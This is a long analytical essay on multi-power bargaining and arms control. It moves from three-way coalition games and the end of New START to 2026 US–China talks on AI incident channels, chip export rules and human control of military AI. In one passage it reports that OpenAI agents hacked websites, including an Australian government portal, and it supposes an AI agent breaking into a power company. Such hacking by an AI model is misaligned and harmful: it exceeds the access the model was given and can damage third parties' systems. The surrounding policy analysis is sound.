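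The notice period involves a similar conflict, because a short one protects the signatories against outsiders but gives them little protection against one another. Finke chose four months so that the signatories could respond if an outsider bought enough chips to catch up, and would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. China would have only four months to prepare for an American withdrawal, and its best public models are three to eight months behind. The Washington naval treaty required two years' notice, about as long as it took to make real progress on a battleship.

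Finke also assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and cites a statement by leading AI figures from the United States and China. Such fear would make intrusive inspections easier to accept, as it did for nuclear power plants. But the people who signed that statement do not decide whether foreign inspectors may enter a military data centre.

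## Bargaining among three or more great powers

Two powers have a zone of agreement whenever their minimum terms add up to no more than the total they are dividing. An agreement among three powers must also give each pair at least as much as the two could get by combining against the third. Three powers may therefore have no zone of agreement even when any two of them would have one on their own.

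### Why no division may be stable

Suppose A, B and C are equally strong and are dividing stakes worth 1. Any two can defeat the third and seize everything in a war that destroys 0.1, leaving them 0.9 to share. An equal split gives each power about 0.33, so A and B would gain by attacking C and taking 0.45 each. C can offer A 0.50 to change sides and keep 0.40 for itself. B would then get nothing, so it can offer C 0.45, and the bidding continues.

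A division is stable only if every pair already has at least the 0.9 it could seize. With xA, xB and xC as the three shares, this means

xA + xB ≥ 0.9, xA + xC ≥ 0.9 and xB + xC ≥ 0.9.

Adding the three conditions counts each power's share twice, so the shares must total at least half of 2.7, or 1.35, but there is only 1 to divide.

If a pair can seize w, the same sum gives 3w/2 ≤ 1, or

w ≤ 2/3.

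Three equal powers therefore have a stable division only if a war of two against one would destroy at least a third of the stakes. Game theorists call the set of stable divisions the *core*. The core is empty when w is 0.9. When w is two-thirds, it contains only the equal split, and when w is 0.6, it contains every division that gives no power more than 0.4 of the stakes.

If the powers are unequal, a stable division exists only if the amounts that the three pairs could seize add up to no more than 2. Suppose A could seize 0.9 with either partner, while B and C together could seize only 0.2. These amounts total exactly 2, so the only stable division gives 0.8 to A and 0.1 each to B and C. A very strong power can thus make a settlement easier to find, though the other two may dislike its terms.

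An empty core also involves a commitment problem. If each pair is equally likely to form, each power can expect 0.30 on average, less than the one-third it would get from an equal split. All three would therefore agree not to gang up on one another if someone could enforce the agreement. Without enforcement, two of them would always gain by breaking it.

This kind of instability is less of a danger among nuclear powers, because a joint attack on one would probably destroy far more than a third of what the attackers hoped to win. It remains possible when two powers can exclude a third power without losing much themselves, for example through a trade agreement.

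### Why the victors might spare the loser

The coalition example ignores what happens after the war. Once A and B have eliminated C, the stronger of the two may eliminate the other. *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) therefore assumes that leaders want more resources but also want their countries to survive. It distinguishes a system in which no state's existence is threatened from one in which no state's resources are threatened either.

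Suppose A has resources of 120, B has 100 and C has 80, and the larger total wins any war. A and B threaten to divide C between them. C can save itself by giving A 30, which brings A to 150, half of all the resources. B and C together can no longer defeat A. A also has nothing to gain by joining B against C, because B would need all of C's remaining 50 to be safe from A afterwards.

Growth can upset this arrangement. If B's resources rise from 100 to 120, B and C together have 170 and can defeat A. In *The Balance of Power*, Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989) added unequal growth, geography, preventive war and the costs of war to the theory. They found a basic conflict between the roles of "balancer" and "central power". In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook examined when a balance of power or collective security can protect every state without an outside enforcer.

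### How a third state can cause a war

A third state can also cause a war between two others that would have settled on their own, even without an alliance. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016; a dyad is a pair) models three states that disagree about a policy rather than about shares of a prize. They know one another's strength, aims and costs of war, and any agreement will hold, which rules out the usual explanations for war. The states receive the proposal most likely to keep the peace, as if from a neutral mediator, and each either accepts it or attacks one of the others. If war breaks out, the state left out can join in, and the winner sets the policy.

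In one of Gallop's examples, policies run from 0 to 1. A wants 0, B wants 0.1 and C wants 1. B is three times as strong as either A or C. War would hurt A and C each as much as moving the policy 0.1 further from what they want, and would hurt B as much as moving it 0.5 further from what B wants.

If B did not exist, A and C would have even odds in a war, and the resulting policy would average 0.5. Allowing for the cost of fighting, they could settle on anything from 0.4 to 0.6. With B present, A could instead attack B. C would then join in, and B would probably win and set the policy at 0.1. The policy would average 0.26, so A would rather start this war than accept anything above 0.36. C still insists on at least 0.4, because it could do that well by fighting A while B stayed out. No policy satisfies both A and C, so war follows.

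A attacks the state it most nearly agrees with, to drag that state into a war A will probably win. This is an odd case of a more general problem. Two states have only one possible war to compare with a settlement. With three, each state has two possible targets, so a settlement has to be better than six possible attacks. Gallop sees Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon as a real example. Israel wanted a friendly government there and Syria wanted a compliant one, no compromise could satisfy both, and the prospect of fighting Syria did not deter Israel.

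Gallop's statistical evidence comes from a standard dataset of military disputes between states. About 15% of disputes with more than two participants escalated to war, compared with 2% of those with two. Among disputes with exactly three participants, about 10% escalated to war. This fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because serious disputes attract more participants, and a war that spreads will have many participants whatever started it.

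Gallop also calculated the model's outcome for 6,888,000 combinations of strength, aims and costs. War occurred in about 1.1% of them. It was more common when the states' aims were further apart, and less common when their strengths were more unequal.

The result depends on what the dispute is about. Gallop shows that if three states are only dividing a good, and each fights for itself, some peaceful division always exists. The coalition example has a different result because two powers can agree beforehand how to share what they seize. *Multilateral War Bargaining* (Krainin 2014) also finds that three fully informed states always avoid war if nothing changes over time, although the threat of war determines which alliances they form.

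*Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War* considers a state with a rival on each side. War can break out on both fronts even if only one of the two relationships involves hidden information. The second rival may join in because it fears facing a stronger neighbour later, as in the Napoleonic Wars. Or the state in the middle may attack one rival to improve its position against the other, as in the First World War.

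### When a third power helps

The same model shows how a third state can keep the peace. Suppose A, B and C are equally strong and want policies of 0, 0.5 and 1. War would cost A 0.125, B 0.5 and C 0.1. If C stayed out of a war between A and B, A would reject any policy above 0.375. C needs at least 0.4, so no policy would satisfy both.

But C would join the war. If A and B fought alone, the resulting policy would be an average of 0.75 away from what C wants. Joining would reduce that distance to 0.5, though C would lose 0.1 by fighting. A knows this and will accept anything up to 0.625, so A and B could agree on any policy from 0.4 to 0.625. Gallop thinks the United States has this effect on China's choices over Taiwan.

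A third state's threat to join a war against A works only if A believes it, though A may be mistaken. Gallop points out that if no settlement would satisfy all three states, peace may depend on one of them overestimating the forces against it. War could then break out if all three had full information, even though such information usually helps two rivals avoid war.

A guarantor could solve the coalition problem by promising to defend whichever power the other two attacked. It would only need to reduce the attackers' expected gain from 0.9 to two-thirds, not make an attack impossible. An outside power can also give the parties more to divide, as the United States did with large aid programmes for Egypt and Israel after their 1979 peace treaty.

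A mediator without money or troops can do less, but it can help rivals find terms they would all accept, if such terms exist. In Gallop's example of war, however, the states already receive the best possible proposal, and it fails because no policy is acceptable to all of them.

### Force levels that cannot all be met

Powers negotiating limits on weapons often measure their needs against one another's forces. Two powers that each insist on having at least as many warheads as the other can agree on any equal number. Now suppose A and B each insist on matching the other two powers combined. If nA, nB and nC are the numbers of warheads, they require

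nA ≥ nB + nC and nB ≥ nA + nC.

Adding these and cancelling leaves 0 ≥ 2nC. The demands can be met only if C has no warheads at all.

The same thing happens if A insists on matching both rivals combined and B insists only on equality with A. Suppose A and B have 1,550 warheads each and C has 600. A builds up to 2,150, B follows, and A then needs 2,750. Each round adds 600, even if C builds nothing.

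A and B might each settle for at least a fraction f of the other two powers' combined total. If A and B have n warheads each, C can have up to n(1 − f)/f. If n is 1,550, C could have about 517 warheads when f is 75%, or 1,033 when f is 60%. If all three powers insist on the same fraction, that fraction cannot be more than half, and if it is exactly half, they must all have equal forces.

The Washington naval treaty of 1922 gave Britain and the United States equal limits on capital ship tonnage and gave Japan 60% of that amount. Britain and the United States were therefore each allowed 62.5% of the other two powers' combined tonnage. They could accept this more easily because a war between them seemed unlikely.

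The number of warheads a power needs depends on their purpose. Suppose it wants 200 to survive any attack so that it can retaliate, and 40% of its warheads would survive because they are on submarines at sea. It then needs 500, and its rivals can each have 500 too. But if it also wants to be able to destroy its rivals' missiles before launch, it needs more warheads as their forces grow, and the powers' demands may become incompatible. In 2023 Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said that the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors combined to deter them.

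### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026) reports that under the treaty each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads and 700 missiles and bombers, and that the two exchanged data and allowed inspections. Russia had suspended its participation in February 2023.

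According to Larson and Tandon (2026), in *US says new nuclear deal should include China*, Putin offered to keep the limits for another year, but Trump did not accept and called for a new treaty. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said a treaty with only one nuclear power was inappropriate when the United States faced several. He expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

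The United States has called for a new multilateral arms control agreement, but other governments have set conflicting conditions. CNA's *US calls for new multilateral arms control agreement* (2026) puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, compared with around 4,000 each for the United States and Russia. China's ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, said China would not join negotiations "at this stage" and that the states with the largest arsenals were mainly responsible for disarming. His Russian counterpart, Gennady Gatilov, said Russia would in principle join multilateral talks if Britain and France did too. Britain's ambassador appeared to reject the idea, pointing to his country's small arsenal.

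None of the three largest nuclear powers publicly insists on matching the other two combined, but their demands about who must take part could lead to the same impasse. Suppose Washington wanted as many warheads as Russia and China together, while Moscow wanted as many as the United States, Britain and France together. Each would be counting its rival's partners but not its own, so both could be satisfied only if China, Britain and France had no warheads. Those three countries have about 1,100 between them.

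Putin's offer suggests that the United States and Russia had a zone of agreement on their own, at least for a year. DiNanno's explanation implies that China's growing arsenal eliminated it by raising American minimum terms. This is uncertain, because the refusal may also have been a tactic to bring China into negotiations, or a way to keep the option of deploying more warheads.

China has little to gain from a freeze. Larson and Tandon cite an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that China has added about 100 warheads a year since 2023, and a freeze would hold its arsenal at a fraction of the size of the American and Russian ones. While New START lasted, China benefited from the limits on its rivals without accepting any itself, which was one of DiNanno's complaints. That benefit ended with the treaty. If the United States and Russia now build up, China may see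 more value in a three-way limit, or it may decide that it needs more warheads.

### What the Shenzhen summit produced

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Putin had proposed the meeting in October, according to WGCU's *Trump, Xi and Putin meet as global alliances hang in the balance* (2026). Trump wanted to discuss cutting nuclear arsenals, while Xi preferred general statements about peace and economic stability. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI at a separate meeting that day.

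The three leaders issued a four-point declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full. In the last point, they repeat a formula that Reagan and Gorbachev adopted in 1985, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no limits and no date. Putin conceded afterwards that the goals were not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

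The summit did not change the conditions that the governments had set in February. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China still wants large American and Russian cuts before it accepts limits, though Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a system for communicating in a crisis. On November 20, Sergei Ryabkov told the Russian news agency Interfax that he saw no grounds to expect formal arms control talks soon, whether with the United States alone or with China as well. He called the declaration a common denominator that might become a starting point. He also insisted that nuclear risks could not be separated from the other factors in strategic stability, including new military technologies. Linking these issues could let governments trade concessions across them, but it also gives each government more reasons to refuse an agreement.

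Measures that do not depend on the size of each arsenal may be easier to agree on. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China promise to notify one another of missile launches. The United States and Russia already have such an agreement, as do China and Russia, so only the United States and China lack one. China has resisted new commitments of this kind, but it voluntarily notified the United States and others before missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Britain and France already give notice of their launches and could easily join, which might help persuade China.

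A more ambitious proposal would apply New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers to the United States, Russia and China alike. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, cited by the European Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China would be unlikely to exceed that number even if it loaded every launcher it has. China could therefore accept the limit without giving up much. The United States would have to accept that Russia and China could together deploy twice as many launchers as it did, and without formal inspections it might not trust them to keep to the limit.

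## The talks between the United States and China on AI

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to warn each other of incidents, but they set no limit on the AI either country may build. The two governments may have incompatible minimum terms for a limit. They may also be hiding what they would accept, distrust each other's promises, or be constrained by politics at home. The reasons for the stalemate seem to vary by issue.

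### From Beijing to Shenzhen

An earlier meeting between officials of the two countries, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). But that November, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

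The Trump administration took little interest in the subject until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic held back its model Mythos because it feared hackers would exploit it. China then suggested a formal dialogue led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a Chinese vice finance minister, according to a source quoted in the Deccan Herald's *Tech rivalry, distrust sap summit hopes for Trump-Xi AI push*. Trump and Xi met in Beijing on May 14 and 15. On May 19 the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

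Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The Chinese government's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and a plan for the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the same dialogue and channel, but schedules the next exchange "by" November, where the Chinese text has "in" November. The leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the fact sheet, but the Chinese list doesn't include this agreement. Trump uses the new term for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake, so an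 American statement about SI isn't necessarily about systems far more capable than people.

On November 10 Bessent outlined plans to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, to preserve human control and to report serious incidents directly. He did not say whether the channel for reporting incidents was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

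The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account reported by Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contains this understanding. Xi's remark is consistent with the understanding but does not mention the armed forces.

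A fourth meeting should follow at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Trump has said Xi will come, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German investors' article based on a South China Morning Post report, lists trade, AI regulation and Taiwan as topics but mentions a possible result only on tariffs. The two countries' trade truce expires on January 10, 2027.

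### What each government has ruled out

American officials insist that the United States keep its lead in AI. "We must stay ahead," Bessent said after Shenzhen, and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Trump also opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Yet he said on the same trip that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. Bessent said the most advanced chip China may buy is the H200, a second-tier product of the American company Nvidia.

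China openly rejects American export restrictions. The evidence that it also refuses to slow its AI development is less direct. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). Both statements are American accounts of China's views. In Washington, Xi himself spoke of managing AI for good and keeping it under human control.

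Foreign Minister Wang Yi came closer to stating Chinese minimum terms. In May, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September, both governments had added "respect" before those words. Wang said that respect covers each side's core interests and that fairness means not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*.

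These demands can be compatible. Only one country can be first, but an American lead of a few months would satisfy Bessent without giving the United States an absolute advantage. The demands become incompatible if Washington wants a lead that China can never close, or if China also insists on coming first. China may do so, since its 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

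### The November chip rule

Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips can rent time on them in other countries. On November 16, the US Commerce Department filed a rule to restrict this, and it put the rule into force on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A US rule now requires a licence from anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the combined maximum power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule can also apply to chips installed earlier if the data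 centre starts renting them to Chinese companies, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that report their shipments.

China has a lot at stake. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The article also reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the rule a violation of the leaders' understandings and threatened unspecified countermeasures.

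China's first move, however, was conciliatory. On November 24 it extended its suspension of a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, so it could easily have retaliated by letting the ban return. The extension lasts only until January 10, so China can decide again after Miami whether to restore the ban.

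On November 30 China announced export controls on certain legged robots, effective December 29. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) gives the official explanation, that the robots have military uses such as reconnaissance. The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) notes that the measure came two weeks before Miami and could give China leverage. Both explanations may be right, since a government that wants leverage has good reason to restrict a product when it can justify the restriction on security grounds.

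### Warnings, testing and human control

The zone of agreement is clearest on incident warnings. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American agents did the same to Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might take it for an attack, and both governments would want to prevent that mistake. According to the investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the two sides have yet to settle what counts as an incident and who would handle the warnings on each side.

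Hidden information is the main obstacle here, and a phone line does not remove it. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, Beijing sees a 30% chance that Washington ordered it, and Beijing will retaliate if it puts that chance above 20%. A call denying responsibility would not change Beijing's estimate, because Washington would make the same call after a deliberate attack. But suppose American officials also hand over the agent's records and shut it down while Chinese engineers watch. If they could do this after 90% of real accidents but only 20% of disguised attacks, Beijing's estimate would fall to about 9%. The phone line is therefore much more useful if both sides agree beforehand what evidence a caller should provide.

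Exchanging methods for testing models also benefits both countries, since neither wants criminals to use its models to build bioweapons. But discussing tests can reveal what a country's models can do and where they are weak. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials recommend the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read the same argument and may decide to share less.

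The 2024 understanding on human control over nuclear use is close to self-enforcing, because a leader has reason to keep humans in charge of that decision whatever the rival does. The promise reported from Shenzhen covers far more decisions and is harder to keep. China's armed forces have tried to use AI to decide faster than an adversary can, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, whom VOA quotes. The Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. The two militaries face a commitment problem, since each might gain by taking its people out of some decisions while the other keeps them in. The word "involved" could also mean very little, since an officer with five seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved. Liao thinks commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine unless the two governments define which decisions must stay with humans.

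### Chips and copied models

Much of the dispute over chips, though not all of it, is a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose selling China more chips would lower the American chance of leading in AI from 0.70 to 0.66. If leading is worth 1 to each country, the United States loses 0.04 and China gains 0.04. If American companies also earn profits worth 0.01, and Chinese companies make better products worth 0.02, the sale leaves the United States 0.03 worse off and China 0.06 better off. A deal is possible if China can offer something in return, such as a dependable supply of minerals, that is worth more than 0.03 to the United States and that China would lose less than 0.06 by providing.

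Trading American chips for Chinese gallium is difficult because neither side can rely on the other to keep supplying. Washington cannot take back chips it has sold if Beijing stops shipping gallium, which it can do at any time. China, in turn, worries about rented chips and future deliveries, which Washington can cut off, as it has just shown. Distrust of promises therefore explains much of the dispute, even if the two sides' minimum terms are compatible.

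Rented computing power might be easier to trade than chips, because the supplier can withdraw it if the customer's government breaks a deal. The protection is only partial, since the customer would keep any model it had already trained. The November rule requires licences rather than imposing a flat ban, so Washington could in principle trade access in this way. But the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that issued the rule, presents it only as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions.

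Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips while they tried to build their own. Orders may be low because the chips are too weak to be worth buying, in which case a better chip would attract more. But if Chinese buyers are holding back because they fear depending on a supplier that may cut them off, only a more reliable promise of supply would persuade them to order.

Domestic politics also affects the chip dispute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the government was split over issuing the rule. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and Nvidia's chief executive,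 Jensen Huang, had resigned over an affair with an alleged Chinese spy, which strengthened calls for tougher controls. Trump then lobbied successfully for Huang's return. A researcher at China's Commerce Ministry told Bloomberg that Beijing was being patient because American agencies had "different practices". Xi also wants calm relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027. In the formula for war, a state with more to lose from conflict has lower minimum terms, so his patience may not outlast the congress.

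The dispute over copied models depends more on facts that only one side knows. In September the United States accused six Chinese companies of *distillation*, training a cheaper model on the outputs of a more expensive one, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Chinese embassy called such allegations baseless, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*. If the companies acted alone, Beijing might be willing to stop them in exchange for something. If Beijing approved the copying, the United States would need to check that it kept any promise to end it. That would be difficult because a developer often cannot tell who is behind an account that sends its model millions of questions.

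### Limits on capability

No official account of the three meetings mentions a limit on how capable AI may become. One serious possibility is that the two governments' minimum terms are incompatible. In the race model, there is no deal that both governments would accept if they expect gains from speed and put the chance of a shared disaster below about 7%. Trump's remark about trillions of dollars suggests that he expects large gains.

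China's suspicion of a trap also fits another explanation, which is that a simple freeze could leave it worse off than racing even if other limits would not. Suppose the total stakes are worth 1 and both governments think a race has a 10% chance of ending in a disaster that would destroy the stakes and inflict a further loss of 1 on each country. Suppose also that speed brings no net gain. The United States thinks it has a 70% chance of winning the race, so it needs at least 0.53 of the stakes from an agreement. China thinks it has an even chance and needs 0.35. A freeze that preserved the American lead and split the stakes 70–30 would therefore be worse for China than racing. But the two minimums total only 0.88, so both countries would prefer any agreement that gave the United States between 0.53 and 0.65 and China the rest. China's share could include access to chips. In that case, China's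 refusal of a simple freeze would be little evidence that it would refuse every limit.

American policy in 2026 shows that minimum terms on AI can change. Just before the Beijing summit, the analyst Aalok Mehta told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. Alarm over Mythos helped bring about such talks within months. This suggests that Washington had held back more because of its beliefs about how dangerous AI was than because of any settled objection to dealing with China, although agreeing to talk is a much smaller step than accepting a limit.

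| Issue | Diagnosis that fits best in December 2026 | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Hidden information about who caused an incident | One side ignores calls even when the caller offers proof |
| Exchange of testing practice | Fear of revealing weaknesses | One side refuses even tests on public models |
| Human control of nuclear use | No serious obstacle | Either side gives a machine authority to launch |
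| Human control of other military decisions | Distrust of promises | Both reject clear definitions even with good inspection |
| Chips | Distrust of promises, made worse by domestic politics | Both reject a reversible exchange that their leaders could defend at home |
| Copying of models | Hidden information about who is responsible | Evidence that Beijing directs the copying and would not trade it away |
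| Limits on capability | Unclear, with deadlock possible | Either side accepts a limit once it comes with payment, inspection or new evidence of danger |

Official summaries are poor evidence for any of these diagnoses. They include only what both governments are willing to publish and omit some things the leaders agreed on, as the reported military understanding shows. The two governments' summaries of the same conversation can also differ. After the American and Chinese foreign ministers spoke on November 11, only the State Department's summary mentioned denuclearization. The lack of any mention of capability limits could mean that nobody raised them, that one side refused, or that both wanted to explore the idea in private. Records of offers and refusals would settle the matter, but governments usually withhold those for decades.

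### What negotiators can do with a diagnosis

If the obstacle is hidden information about incidents, officials should agree on what proof to exchange and then rehearse the exchange. In the Deccan Herald, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, suggests a "no-blame" hotline for suspected AI incidents. The newspaper also reports American complaints that China often fails to answer the existing military hotline. Regular test calls would show whether the new hotline works better before anyone needs it.

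Small, reversible exchanges suit governments that distrust each other's promises. The United States could issue short-term licences for rented computing power while China keeps exporting minerals, and each could stop if the other did. The trade truce already works somewhat like this. Its short extensions give both sides little time to exploit a concession, though they also risk a new dispute every few months.

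Domestic politics is a reason to keep some subjects apart. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who has taken part in unofficial talks, suggests handling chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere for talks on AI. This would help keep a new export rule from disrupting the incident channel. But it would be a mistake to separate chips from talks on a capability limit, because access to chips may be the only concession large enough to interest China. Unofficial dialogues at universities and think tanks, described in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026), are a good place to try out packages that exchange chips for a limit, since a professor can suggest a concession without committing a president to it.

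If the two governments really are deadlocked over capability limits, more meetings about limits will not help. Negotiators would do better to prepare a draft and wait for something that changes the minimum terms, as Mythos did. Shared research on the danger could change those terms sooner, or show that they are not going to change.

### Whether modest deals matter

Sceptics think the agreements of 2026 are easy because neither country has to give anything up. Neither wants a machine to start a war, so a promise not to allow it changes little, and both keep racing. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found that the Beijing summit produced few major new deals. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Small deals also show little sign of leading to larger ones. Sullivan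 called the 2024 nuclear understanding "a breaking of the seal", but the two governments did little more together on AI until Mythos alarmed them.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports no major breakthrough from the September summit, but cites analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. A channel that prevented one mistaken retaliation would be worthwhile even if the race continued unchanged and no treaty followed. The sceptics are right that none of these agreements limits capability. Their case is weaker on accidents, because a deal that requires almost nothing of either side can still be very valuable in an emergency.
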